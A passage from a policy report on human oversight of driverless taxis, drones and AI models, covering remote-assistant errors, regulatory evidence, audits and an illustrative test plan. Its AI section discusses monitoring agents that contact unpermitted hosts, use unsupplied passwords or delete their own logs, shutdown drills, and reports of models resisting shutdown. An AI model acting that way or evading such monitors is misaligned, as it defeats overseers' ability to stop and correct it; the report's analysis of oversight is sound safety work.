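| 1 | 168 | 168 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 355 | 178 | 117 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 566 | 189 | 134 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 686 | 171 | 125 | 9.5 |

The total deviation was about four times as high with four requests as with one, mainly because it adds up four vehicles. Guidance was 17% to 34% worse with several requests than with one on the adjusted figures, which are a better measure of its quality. The more obvious effect was that vehicles waited longer for attention and participants ran out of time on more of the requests.

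Choosing from the vehicle's suggested paths worked best, with an average total deviation of 290, compared with 471 for placing points and 570 for drawing. However, this method works only if the vehicle can still propose a usable path. It also makes the assistant more dependent on the vehicle's suggestions, so a company that adopts it needs to check that its assistants notice when every suggested path is bad.

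The participants had no experience of remote work, and professionals might do better. But every request involved similar roadworks, and the simulation had no latency. A real remote assistant might go from a school bus in Austin to a flooded underpass in Phoenix, so switching between requests may impair performance more than it did in the experiment.

### Whether human oversight rules make systems safer

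Weaknesses like these have led some scholars to question laws that rely on human oversight. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in a 2022 article about government algorithms that people are generally unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies still make flawed systems appear acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for errors onto the person overseeing the system. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

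The argument applies readily to driverless vehicles. A regulator might permit software that has trouble recognising a school bus's signals on the grounds that a person will answer its questions. The company can describe its assistants and its software as safeguards against each other's errors. In Austin both safeguards failed together, and a rule that only required an assistant to be available would have made no difference.

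Some kinds of oversight are much easier than others. A judge who uses a risk score to decide whether to detain a defendant has to predict how that person would behave if released, and can never check the prediction if the defendant is detained. A remote assistant who says whether a bus's lights are flashing is answering a factual question, and a recording can usually show afterwards whether the answer was right. A company can therefore find out how often its assistants are wrong and change the task, the display or the training.

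It can also test them during ordinary work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes an airport study in which researchers added simulated threats to the X-ray images that baggage screeners were checking. A taxi company could insert recorded scenes with known answers between real requests, as long as doing so did not delay help for a vehicle that needed it.

The company would have to count missed signals separately from false alarms. Suppose it tests its assistants on 1,000 scenes, and the bus has active signals in 100 of them. An assistant who always answers "No" would be right 90% of the time but wrong in all 100 scenes where a child might be crossing.

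Measuring rare errors also requires large tests. To show with 95% confidence that its assistants give a wrong "No" less than once in 1,000 times, a company would need to test them on about 3,000 scenes with active signals, and they would have to make no mistakes. A team of 70 could do this with 43 scenes each, but the result would measure only the team's overall error rate, so one careless assistant could go unnoticed.

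Measured errors are also a better basis for choosing equipment than staff preferences. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024) compared a camera at the driver's eye level with one on the roof. The 148 remote drivers completed most tasks faster with the roof camera and found the work less frustrating, but their collision rate was the same. A company that had only asked its staff might have described the roof camera as a safety improvement.

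The reply to Green is therefore convincing for narrow questions whose answers the company can and does check. Green's objection still holds where a law requires a person to be available but assumes their judgement is sound.

### What the rules require in training and assessment

Most vehicle and drone rules treat a qualification or a completed course as evidence that remote staff will make good decisions.

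| Role | Training or qualification | Assessment of practical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| California remote assistant | Training for the role | No state test |
| California remote driver | Training for the role, and a permit | No state test of remote driving |
| German Technical Supervisor | Engineering or technician's qualification under the 2022 ordinance; the manufacturer must offer training | No state test of supervision |
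| US drone pilot, Part 107 | Written test of aviation knowledge, with refresher training every two years | No flight test |
| US flight coordinator, proposed Part 108 | Mainly the operator's responsibility; no FAA pilot certificate | No FAA flight test |
| EU drone pilot, standard scenarios | Theory examination and practical training | Yes, including recovery from a simulated lost link |

The EU drone rules are the strongest on this point because pilots must demonstrate how they would respond when something goes wrong. The vehicle rules rely more on indirect evidence, such as a German supervisor's engineering degree, which does not show that the supervisor would notice a child behind a parked van in compressed video.

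Similarly, the written test for Part 107 can show that a pilot knows when to give way to a helicopter, but not that the pilot will notice the helicopter in time. The proposed flight coordinators would depend even more on the quality of their employer's training.

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that remote operation differs enough from ordinary driving to need its own rules on training. Based on the Austin case, an assessment could show candidates recorded scenes with low sun, partly hidden signals and other drivers breaking the law, and have them answer the same questions that the taxis send to remote staff. Candidates would also need the option of replying "I can't tell", and the vehicle would have to treat that reply as a reason to stay where it is.

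Staff would need to retake the assessment after any major software change. An assistant who has spent a year confirming that junctions are clear may be unprepared if an update adds questions about school buses. Even rewording an existing question can change the meaning of a "No" answer.

### Deciding whether to stop an AI model

People who oversee AI models face the same difficulties, and the evidence they have to interpret is less familiar. An engineer who receives an alert at 3 AM may have to read hundreds of logged actions to work out what an agent was doing. Most previous alerts may have been harmless, the agent's explanation may sound reasonable, and several other agents may need attention. OpenAI's on-call staff had the power to stop an evaluation after the alert of 27 June 2026, but they misjudged what they were seeing and let it continue.

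A broad question such as "Is this model misbehaving?" invites disagreement. Narrower ones are easier to answer and check:

- Has the agent contacted a computer outside its permitted list?
- Has it used a password that nobody gave it?
- Has it changed or deleted its own logs?

The company could decide in advance to pause the agent if the engineer answers "Yes" or "I can't tell" to any of these questions. The engineer should answer from the logged actions before reading the agent's explanation or another model's summary. Reading either one first may influence how the engineer interprets everything else, a risk the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as anchoring on the first suggestion.

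The right decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If one alert in 200 is real, pausing the agent every time is worthwhile only if missing a real problem would do at least 199 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. Pausing every time is easy to justify when it delays an internal test by 15 minutes, but harder when hospitals are using the model, so the staff responsible for that model need better evidence or a more selective response.

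A company could train its engineers on recorded incidents mixed with harmless logs, and count both the problems they miss and the agents they stop unnecessarily. These tests would be less conclusive than those for taxi assistants, because experts may disagree about whether an agent exceeded a vague instruction, whereas a recording can show whether a bus's lights were flashing. The company could make the correct answers clear by instructing some test agents to break specific rules, though the logs of a model that misbehaves unprompted may look different.

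AI laws and proposals barely cover this skill. The draft AI Kill Switch Act lists technical abilities but sets no standards for the people who use them. The British "last-resort" clause would require regular exercises, which could test decisions as well as equipment if the regulations required it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, because the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. But someone who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong answer, so a company would have to test its staff's decisions as well as teach them about the bias.

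## What applicants must show before permission is granted

Regulators rarely test remote staff's judgement themselves, and they usually get their information about the link and response times from the applicant too. How much they can rely on this information depends on its form. The table ranks six forms of proof from easiest to hardest to provide with paperwork alone.

| Form of proof | What it can establish about the link | About the staff | About timing |
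|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The applicant accepts responsibility for it | The applicant promises to provide them | The applicant accepts a limit |
| Written description | How it should work | How many people the applicant plans to have, and their tasks | The response time the applicant expects |
| Safety case | Why the applicant considers delays and failures tolerable | Why the applicant considers their number and training sufficient | Whether the expected response would be fast enough |
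| Test data | Delay and data loss on the routes tested | How they handled the requests that arose | Response times in the conditions that occurred |
| Demonstration before the regulator | Whether the backup works when someone cuts the main link | Whether the people on that shift can do the job | The whole time from problem to result, on that day |
| Independent audit | Whether equipment and records match the claims | Whether rosters and past decisions match the claims | Whether the applicant's figures include its slowest cases |

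Self-certification is weak evidence but has some legal value, because an applicant that certifies something false may lose its permit. It offers little protection against an applicant that is sincerely mistaken, such as the firm in the earlier example that had tested its remote commands on only one delivery van at a time.

A safety case makes gaps in an applicant's evidence easier to see. Suppose an applicant claims that it can clear any blocked road within three minutes. It has to argue that it will notice the blockage, that the link will work, that a remote assistant will be available and that the vehicle will find a path. A reviewer who finds plenty of evidence about the link and none about the availability of assistants knows what to ask next. But the applicant chooses which events to consider, so a well-argued case may look complete even if it leaves out power cuts.

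A demonstration is harder to pass with paperwork alone, although the applicant can rehearse it and staff it with its best people. An independent audit belongs at the bottom of the table only if the auditor can see raw records, run tests and arrive unannounced. An auditor who only confirms that the applicant's policies match an industry guideline is doing something closer to reviewing a safety case.

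### What California asks for

California uses most of these forms of proof, but for remote intervention it relies mainly on the weaker ones. The table lists the evidence the California DMV requires in its testing rules, along with one item from its deployment rules.

| Evidence | Form | Does it test remote intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | Self-certification | No |
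| A redundant network monitors the vehicle and its link | Self-certification, with a description | No |
| Screens, joysticks and other remote controls | Description and photographs | No |
| How the manufacturer decides how many assistants to have available | Written description | No |
| Average and maximum latency, and how the manufacturer tested for it | Part of the safety case | The link only |
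| Response times for remote assistance | Part of the safety case | Only if the figures come from real requests |
| How the manufacturer tests its incident response plans | Part of the safety case | Possibly |
| Test miles with a driver on board | Test data | Very little |
| Vehicles immobilised in the past year (deployment only) | Operating data | Partly |

The photographs show that the equipment exists and how many screens a remote assistant has, but a regulator can't tell from them whether the video is clear at night or how often it freezes.

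The latency requirement is better, because the manufacturer must describe the testing that showed its operations were robust at those latencies. It must also explain how the data sent to the remote assistant helps the assistant understand the scene. But the rule does not specify the test routes, the time of day or the number of vehicles connected at once, so a manufacturer could comply by testing a single car on an uncongested network.

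The requirement on incident response comes closest to requiring a drill. The safety case must describe how the manufacturer tests its response plans, and the rule gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through what they would do. This can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to suspend the service, but not technical limits such as a telephone line that takes only four calls at a time. The manufacturer does not have to submit the test results.

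None of these items requires a live trial of remote intervention, with or without a heavy load of requests, and the deployment rules do not appear to add one. The testing rules mention demonstrations of the technology only as something the department may consider when deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

### What the test miles show

A manufacturer must log 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads with a driver on board before it can test without one in California. The requirement is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles. For heavy vehicles it is 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which may be driven outside the state. The manufacturer must already have tested the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, but it decides for itself whether the results were good enough.

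These miles are useful evidence about the driving software but poor evidence about remote staff, because the person in the driver's seat deals with most problems. The manufacturer must report system failures that made the driver take over, and it can record a lost connection as a cause. It does not have to report how long a remote assistant would have taken to help.

The mileage is also too low to include many rare events. Ten cars averaging 15 mph for 12 hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in about four weeks. A manufacturer could easily complete its test miles without encountering a citywide power cut, a flood or an evacuation.

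To deploy a driverless car commercially, the manufacturer must complete another 50,000 miles without a driver on board, or another 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Remote staff matter much more at this stage, and the California DMV requires the application to include a summary of every "vehicle immobilization" in the previous 12 months. The summary must give the location, how long the vehicle was stopped, what staff tried and what got it moving. It must also state whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other vehicles from the same manufacturer were stuck within 50 metres.

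The data on immobilisations are the most informative evidence on remote intervention in the application, but the definition leaves out many stops. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone must retrieve the vehicle or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A taxi that blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a remote assistant gives it a new goal seems not to count, even though the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways a vehicle may have moved. Read literally, the definition would exclude more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco blackout, because those taxis eventually drove on by themselves.

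### Why the state accepts descriptions

After the California DMV receives an application to test, it has ten business days to tell the manufacturer whether any documents are missing. It then reviews the contents and may consult outside experts on the safety case. Manufacturers must describe the safety case but don't have to submit all the supporting evidence. In its explanation of the rules, the DMV says that the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", and that manufacturers need room to explain which methods they used because no single safety standard covers automated driving.

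Both reasons are sensible for driving software, which has a huge volume of test records, but they are much less convincing for remote assistance. A manufacturer could list every request its vehicles sent last month in a spreadsheet, along with how long each one waited. A reviewer could sort the list by waiting time and see the worst cases in a few minutes.

The department can already request any additional information it considers necessary to assess the vehicles' safety, which would probably include waiting times and the results of a drill. Outsiders may still not see the answers, because manufacturers can remove confidential business information from the public version.

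The California Public Utilities Commission's separate approval process for passenger services also relies on documents. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed on 28 January, asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle model. The form classifies the request as one for the commission's staff to decide. Waymo filed it less than six weeks after the blackout, which had considerably changed the evidence about its remote operations. A live drill would have been a reasonable condition for the expansion.

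### The independent audits of Waymo

Waymo has gone further than California requires. In November 2025, it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme and its process for managing safety cases (Waymo, 2025). Waymo says it is the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both.

To assess remote assistance, the auditors examined training and working practices and watched operations at a site for several days. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed a guideline on the uses of remote assistance from AVSC, an industry consortium. To assess the safety case programme, they read policy documents, interviewed staff and compared the process with another AVSC guideline and an international standard.

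The visit makes this better evidence than a written description because auditors who watch assistants at work can notice missing training or confusing screens. But Waymo's announcement gives no response times, staffing levels or error rates, and does not mention a simulated surge or a cut link. Readers can tell from it that Waymo followed the guideline, but not how strict the guideline is.

Soon afterwards, the blackout in December 2025 overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants, and in January 2026 an assistant in Michigan wrongly cleared a taxi to pass a school bus. The audit was evidently not a reliable guide to how the programme would perform under heavy load, though neither failure proves that it was careless. A company can follow good practice and still have too few staff for an emergency, and even well-trained staff make mistakes.

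TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's programme for police officers and firefighters a year earlier, according to Waymo (2024), and that review included practical tests. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that the auditors confirmed on a closed course that the taxis could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. These tests concerned the driving software, so they would not have measured how long a firefighter might wait on the telephone. But they show that an auditor can stage an emergency scene safely, and the same approach would work for a control room.

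A regulator could make such audits more useful by requiring the auditor to publish the longest waits as well as the average wait, to observe shifts of its own choosing without notice, and to run at least one drill.

### Vehicle, place and operator in Germany and the UK

Germany approves the vehicle and its operating area separately, and the two approvals require different evidence. For the vehicle, the Road Traffic Act requires the manufacturer to prove that the radio connection is secure enough for autonomous driving. The manufacturer also makes a binding declaration that the vehicle has the required functions, which is closer to self-certification.

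To get operating area approval, the vehicle's keeper must show that it can be deactivated at all times in the area where it will run. A shuttle may have an excellent connection in the centre of Munich but none in a tunnel on the edge of Hamburg, and an authority that knows the tunnel can ask about it. California, by contrast, collects latency figures for the operation as a whole, so a manufacturer's average may not reveal a street where the link regularly fails.

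Neither German approval expressly requires the supervisor to handle several vehicles at once. A keeper could therefore prove that it can deactivate any shuttle in the area by deactivating them one at a time during a quiet period.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government authorises a vehicle and licenses its operator separately. This suits remote intervention well, because two operators could run identical vehicles with very different control rooms, one with 12 trained people on duty and the other with three.

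The act expects a licensed operator to be of good repute, financially sound and competent, but leaves regulations to set out how an applicant must demonstrate competence. A clean record and sound finances would show little about whether the operator can move 40 stranded vehicles in half an hour. The full scheme is not yet running, so the government still has time to include a practical test of the control room.

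### Matching the evidence to the risk

European drone rules use the most systematic approach. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, the operator works out how dangerous a flight could be to people below and to other aircraft. The result determines which safety measures the flight needs, how good each must be and how strong the proof must be. The proof has three levels:

- **Low:** the operator declares that it meets the requirement.
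- **Medium:** the operator supplies supporting evidence, such as test results or operating experience.
- **High:** a competent third party checks the operator's claim.

The method applies these levels separately to each measure, including command link performance and remote crew training. A survey flight over empty farmland might need only a declaration about its link, while a heavy drone flying over a city would need outside verification.

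It is better to ask for stronger evidence from applicants whose failures could do more harm than to ask every applicant for the same paperwork. In California, a company with ten cars and a company with 3,000 taxis both certify that they will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. If the small company fails to answer, it might block one street, but the large one could stop traffic across a city. It would make sense to accept a certificate from the small company and require an audited drill from the large one.

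The European method depends on an honest risk assessment, and the operator writes the first draft. An operator that underestimates how many people will be below the drone lowers the standard of proof for its own safety measures. The aviation authority therefore has to check the operator's assumptions as carefully as its evidence.

In the United States, the proposed Part 108 uses a simpler, two-tier approach. According to the FAA, lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the agency could issue promptly. Operations with larger fleets or with bigger, heavier or faster aircraft would need a certificate. The FAA would review these operations more thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

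| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the FAA | Quick | Thorough |
| FAA approval of the flying area | Yes | Yes |
| Communications coverage and lost-link procedures | Yes | Yes |
| Safety management system and training programme | Not described as a condition | Yes |

In both tiers, the operator would tell the FAA where its area begins and ends, where its drones take off and land, and roughly how many flights it plans each day. The FAA would also evaluate case by case any proposal to fly multiple drones, so it could ask how many aircraft a flight coordinator can handle when several need attention.

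Manufacturers would test the aircraft in a separate process, against industry consensus standards that the FAA has accepted. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises them to start aligning their designs and documents with those standards. Testing could therefore provide good evidence that a drone detects a lost link, while the evidence about the people supervising it would still be mostly written documents.

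Another weakness of the two tiers is that they sort operators by the size, weight and speed of their operations, none of which measures how much a flight depends on human intervention. A small fleet that needs a coordinator to resolve every conflict over a landing site may need to provide more evidence about its staff than a large fleet that resolves such conflicts automatically.

The FAA may also have difficulty judging whether an operator has adequate arrangements for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's own planning for both.

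### Proof of shutdown before an AI model's release

No law in force appears to require a developer to demonstrate a complete shutdown before releasing a frontier model, and neither do the main proposals. The closest provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply. The conformity assessment for a high-risk system will cover the ability to stop that system, but not the ability to stop the model behind it.

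The U.S. Congress's draft AI Kill Switch Act would not require a demonstration in advance either, but it would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. These standards could eventually provide a benchmark for a demonstration, but companies could ignore them.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill dated 22 July from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The audit requirement would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

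The framework would have to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model. The draft does not list a shutdown test among the required contents. If a developer left shutdown drills out of its framework, an auditor checking compliance with it would have no drill to examine.

A government-licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, have adequate frameworks and safeguards. It could therefore criticise the lack of a drill. The government would have to revoke the organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This gives it a good reason to be strict, which an auditor whose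 income depends on satisfied clients may lack. The Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for these assessments and could include a timed shutdown.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would set up federal testing of advanced models. The government would analyse the results for behaviours such as self-replication and scheming, then recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress. Because these examples concern model behaviour, the programme could easily leave out whether a developer can stop its own copies of a model.

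Leading developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks and reports on their new models. These mostly cover the models' capabilities, safety test results and safeguards. They help in judging how dangerous a model might be, but they are weak evidence that the company could stop every copy within an hour. No major developer appears to have published the results of a timed, complete shutdown drill. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that some models have tried to resist being stopped. Tests of whether a model accepts being stopped provide evidence about the model, not about the company's equipment or staff.

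After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff reported that all work with the model family had stopped, but they had overlooked one version. A drill before the models were in use might have shown that the company's inventory was incomplete.

Such a drill is easiest before release because nobody depends on the model yet. The developer could load it onto some of its own servers, a cloud partner's servers and a machine on a customer's private network. An inspector would then order a shutdown without warning and count the copies that still respond after an hour. The drill would show whether the order reaches all three kinds of location, though not whether it would reach every copy that customers start later.

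### An illustrative test plan for a taxi fleet

The following plan is an illustration and does not come from any regulator. In it, a company has applied to run 200 driverless taxis in one city, with six remote assistants on duty. Each taxi normally sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, so fewer than two assistants are busy on average.

| Test | What happens | Pass mark |
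|---|---|---|
| Surge of requests | The shift on duty receives 450 requests in 30 minutes, including 45 scenes in which it is unsafe to proceed | 95% answered within 60 seconds, none after three minutes, and no unsafe scene cleared |
| Cut link | An inspector disables the main network 30 times, and both networks another 30 times, at places the regulator chooses | With one network left, an assistant can always see the scene and stop the taxi; with none, the taxi always stops within 60 seconds, clear of junctions, tunnels and rail crossings |
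| Unannounced emergency calls | An inspector beside a test taxi calls the emergency line ten times over a month, including at night and once during the surge | Every call answered within 30 seconds, and the taxi held still or moved as directed within three minutes |

The surge simulates a power cut that affects 50 of the taxis, each of which sends a help request every four minutes. With the usual requests from the other 150, that makes 900 requests an hour. The company can replay recorded scenes to its assistants, so no taxi has to block a real street.

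Six assistants can handle only 720 requests an hour. After half an hour, 90 requests would be waiting and a new one would take about seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant, so the company would fail the test. Eight assistants could keep up on average, but under a standard queueing model, about three in ten requests would still wait more than a minute. With nine, about one in 40 would wait that long, and the company would pass.

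The company should be free to pass in other ways, such as calling in extra staff or parking the affected taxis before the queue grows. It would have to use the emergency plan in its application and park any taxis out of the traffic lanes.

The test includes 45 unsafe scenes to check that assistants do not keep up by approving everything. A perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that assistants wrongly clear fewer than about one unsafe scene in 15, so the company would also need the much larger test of judgement described earlier.

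**The cut-link test** needs a safety driver in each taxi. It tests the backup separately because a company may never have used it for video. If all 30 trials succeed, the regulator can again be 95% confident that the failure rate at places like those tested is below about 10%. The regulator should therefore choose difficult places, such as streets between tall buildings. A taxi travelling at 30 km/h covers 500 metres in the 60 seconds allowed, which is usually enough to find somewhere to pull over.

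**The emergency calls** must be unannounced because a company that expects a call can have someone waiting by the phone. Ten calls test reliability much better than one. A company that answers only 80% of calls in time would pass a one-call test four times out of five, but a ten-call test only about once in nine attempts. One that answers 99% in time would pass all ten about nine times out of ten, so the standard is demanding but not unreasonable.

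The permit should state the fleet size and staffing that passed the test. If the company later doubled its fleet to 400 taxis and a similar power cut affected 100 of them, requests would reach 1,800 an hour. That would keep 15 assistants fully occupied, so the original nine would fall behind within minutes.

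## What regulators check afterwards and what they can do

A company can pass every test for a permit and then lose the tested capacity within a year as experienced assistants leave, the fleet doubles, and a software update changes the questions that vehicles send. A regulator can look for such changes through routine data, incident reports, information requests, inspections, drills and audits. California relies mainly on routine data and information requests, which both depend on what the company has recorded.

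### What California collects on stopped vehicles

Manufacturers that test driverless vehicles in California must send the state's DMV a monthly report on immobilised vehicles. This requirement began 120 days after the new rules took effect. If that period ran from 28 April, September was the first full month, and the report on it was due on 15 October. Manufacturers with no immobilisations must still report that, so a missing report can't be mistaken for a month without any.

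Each entry gives much the same details as the summary of immobilisations in a deployment application, such as how long the vehicle was stopped, who or what tried to move it, and whether it blocked emergency services.

These entries could show that the capacity for remote intervention exists in name only. If remote assistants tried and failed to move 40 of the 50 vehicles in a report, the DMV would have good reason to ask what the assistants' commands can do.

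The report does not include when the vehicle requested help or when an assistant answered. If a van stood for 25 minutes, the regulator cannot tell from the report whether an assistant replied in 10 seconds but could not solve the problem, or nobody replied for 20 minutes. The regulator therefore cannot tell whether the company needs better tools or more staff.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wanted the state to collect similar information about emergency calls. It objected that the 30-second limit relied only on self-certification, and asked for monthly figures on how many calls reached qualified staff within 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or later. The adopted testing rules do not require these figures. They would have been easy to collect and useful, because they show the longest waits as well as the typical ones.

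### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public figures on driverless testing in California were counts of "disengagements". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode after a failure was detected or when safe operation required it. The new rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, defined as cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably.

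The California DMV says the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Commenters had also complained about the work the reports involved. The old definition was narrower than the DMV's description of it, so some companies may have reported more than the text required.

Dropping the old measure was probably right, because it made a company look worse when its test drivers took over early, as a cautious company would want them to. The new measure has a different weakness, which is that the manufacturer decides whether a malfunction occurred. If a test driver brakes because the car is approaching a pedestrian crossing too fast, the manufacturer is not allowed to leave out a failure just because a simulation shows that the car would have stopped in time. But its engineers could conclude that the system was working normally and the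 driver was nervous, in which case the manufacturer would not have to report anything.

Regulators learn little about remote intervention from either measure. A remote assistant who responds to a taxi's request for guidance does not deactivate autonomous mode, so the response did not count as a disengagement before and does not count as a system failure now. The testing rules do not require a routine count of how often vehicles need remote help.

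### Two ways to count a stopped taxi

The California Public Utilities Commission counts stoppage events, while the DMV counts immobilisations, which must happen in an active travel lane and end with someone retrieving or driving the vehicle. The two counts can differ widely for the same street.

| What happens | Stoppage event? | Immobilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi blocks a fire station for 90 seconds until a remote assistant gives it a new goal | No | No |
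| A taxi blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a remote assistant gives it a new goal | Yes | No, on a literal reading |
| A taxi parks safely out of traffic, cannot continue, and a crew collects it an hour later | Yes | No |
| A taxi breaks down in a lane and a crew drives it away after five minutes | Yes | Yes |

Of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the San Francisco blackout, at most 63 could have been immobilisations. A reader given only one of these figures might imagine either 1,593 blocked streets or just a few broken-down taxis.

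In September 2024, before the commission adopted its definition, Waymo objected that some of the stops it counts may not have needed outside help. Even so, overcounting is easier to correct than undercounting, because the commission cannot recover stops that nobody reported. If reports gave the duration and location of each stoppage event, the commission could set aside the harmless ones.

The total number of minutes that vehicles blocked a traffic lane would be more informative than either count, provided the company also reported the longest single obstruction. A hundred taxis that each block a lane for three minutes and one taxi that blocks a lane for five hours both add up to 300 minutes, but they call for different remedies.

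### What the companies withhold

At a conference in the commission's proceeding on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the blackout figure, but said it was not giving up its confidentiality claims over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff assist their vehicles and how often this changes what a vehicle does. His office reported that all seven withheld the frequency. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the driverless truck company Aurora, which Markey's office published with the other six.

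| Company | Reason for withholding the frequency | Related information it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies, and operational details are commercially sensitive | Offered a private briefing |
| May Mobility | It changes constantly, companies measure it differently, and it would help competitors | None |
| Motional | None | Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote sessions in 2022 to about 6% |
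| Nuro | Security, privacy and commercial confidentiality | None |
| Tesla | Trade secrets | Staff help only when the vehicle or a rider requests it |
| Waymo | Trade secrets, and the raw number says little about performance | Requests per mile have fallen, and taxis resolve most requests before anyone answers |
| Zoox | None | Pointed to its public crash reports |

May Mobility is right that figures from different companies may not be comparable, which is a reason for a regulator to define the measure, as the commission did for stoppage events. Waymo's point about raw requests is also fair, since a taxi that requests help but then resolves the situation itself has not relied on anyone. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and that figure would exclude those requests.

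Motional's figures show that the type of help its vehicles need has changed, but not whether the amount has. For example, if staff handled 100 sessions in 2022 and 1,000 now, sessions about other problems would have risen from 10 to 940.

The trade secret argument is strongest against publishing last week's figures for each city and much weaker against giving them to a regulator. Waymo already breaks its requests down by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing, so supplying the figures would take little extra work. California's rules let a manufacturer submit a redacted version for the public if it justifies each redaction. The state could also publish annual totals several months late, when competitors would learn less from them.

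Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo treated its answer as confidential in a letter dated 17 February, 36 days after a remote assistant wrongly cleared one of its taxis to pass a school bus in Austin. The public learned of the assistant's role from the National Transportation Safety Board on 3 March. The board's limits on what parties to an investigation can publish may partly explain Waymo's silence, but Waymo cited business confidentiality.

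Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on 31 March to investigate remote assistance. The agency's November review of Waymo's school bus recall is much narrower. NHTSA has direct authority over Zoox through the federal exemption under which the company's vehicles operate. According to Zoox, the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

The commission opened a review of its rules for driverless passenger services in August 2025, and asked companies about the blackout as part of it. The DMV's April rules did not change the commission's requirements, as Inside Global Tech points out, so any better measure of stoppages in passenger service would have to come from that review or from new legislation.

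### Information requests, police notices and inspections

The California DMV can send a manufacturer a preliminary information notice to get the basic facts about an incident, or a request for information to get a fuller account. A credible report from the public is enough to justify a preliminary notice. In both cases, the DMV can ask for video, the software version and a list of every other incident of the same type. The list may be the most valuable part, since the reported incident may be one of many.

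Manufacturers normally have a "reasonable time" to reply to a DMV request, though the DMV can set a shorter limit if it suspects an imminent hazard. Ignoring a request is grounds for suspension. The weakness of these powers is that someone has to notice an incident first. If emergency callers wait three minutes every Friday night and nobody complains, the DMV has little reason to ask about the delays.

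Police officers can supply information that does not come from the company. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority because the vehicle seemed dangerous.

The procedure leaves room for dispute about when a manufacturer's deadline starts after a traffic stop. The officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration papers, but the deadline runs from when the manufacturer receives it. A company could argue that it received nothing until an employee retrieved the notice from the vehicle. The rules require the officer to send the DMV a copy only when there was no traffic stop. Requiring a copy every time would solve the problem.

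Investigators also need companies to keep the records. California manufacturers must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. The testing rules do not appear to require anything similar for remote assistance sessions. If they don't, a company could decide how long to keep the evidence of an error like the one in Austin, where nobody was hit.

Companies keep records for their own purposes. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle, Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts. But May Mobility permanently deletes its logs and data after set retention periods, and none of the seven replies includes the length of those periods. A regulator who asks about a pattern after a year may find that much of the evidence has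 been deleted.

The testing rules contain few provisions for inspecting remote operations. Inspectors can examine the working hours and drug-test records of remote drivers of heavy trucks at the manufacturer's terminal. The rules give them no comparable right to see how long vehicles waited for a remote assistant, or to enter a control room unannounced. A visit on a busy Friday evening would show how many desks were occupied and how long the queue was. California would need Waymo's cooperation to make such a visit in the Philippines, where state officials have no authority.

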